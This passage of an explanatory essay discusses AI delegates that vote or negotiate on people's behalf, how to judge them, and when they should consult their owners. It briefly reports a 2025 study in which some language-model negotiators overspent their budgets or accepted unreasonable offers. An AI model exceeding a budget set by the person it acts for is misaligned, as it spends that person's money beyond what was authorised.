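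Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, who include developers of the Habermas Machine, suggest judging a digital representative by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would if the person took part. This test is reasonable for a group of five, where each member can change the result, but far too lenient for a large election, where even a representative that voted at random would almost never change the outcome.

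Negotiation requires more knowledge of the person than voting does. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the report of the Columbia study, mentions negotiating, working or dating on someone's behalf as possible uses of twins. An AI buying a used car for someone needs to know the most she would pay, how much she cares about colour and mileage, and when she would rather walk away. If the seller obtains the AI's model of her and learns that her limit is $9,000, he has no reason to accept $8,000. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain as buyers and sellers, and found that some models consistently got better deals than others. Some also overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable offers. An accurate model of the buyer would not have prevented those failures, because they did not come from misreading the buyer.

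A negotiating delegate can apply the ask-or-act rule directly by settling small matters itself and calling its owner before an expensive purchase. The rule gives the wrong answer for voting if a designer applies it to one voter at a time. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a wrong one does the voter almost no harm. Every delegate would therefore be free to vote without asking, even though their votes together decide the result. The designer has to weigh the harm of a wrong result to the whole electorate against the effort of asking a random sample of voters before the delegates' votes take effect.
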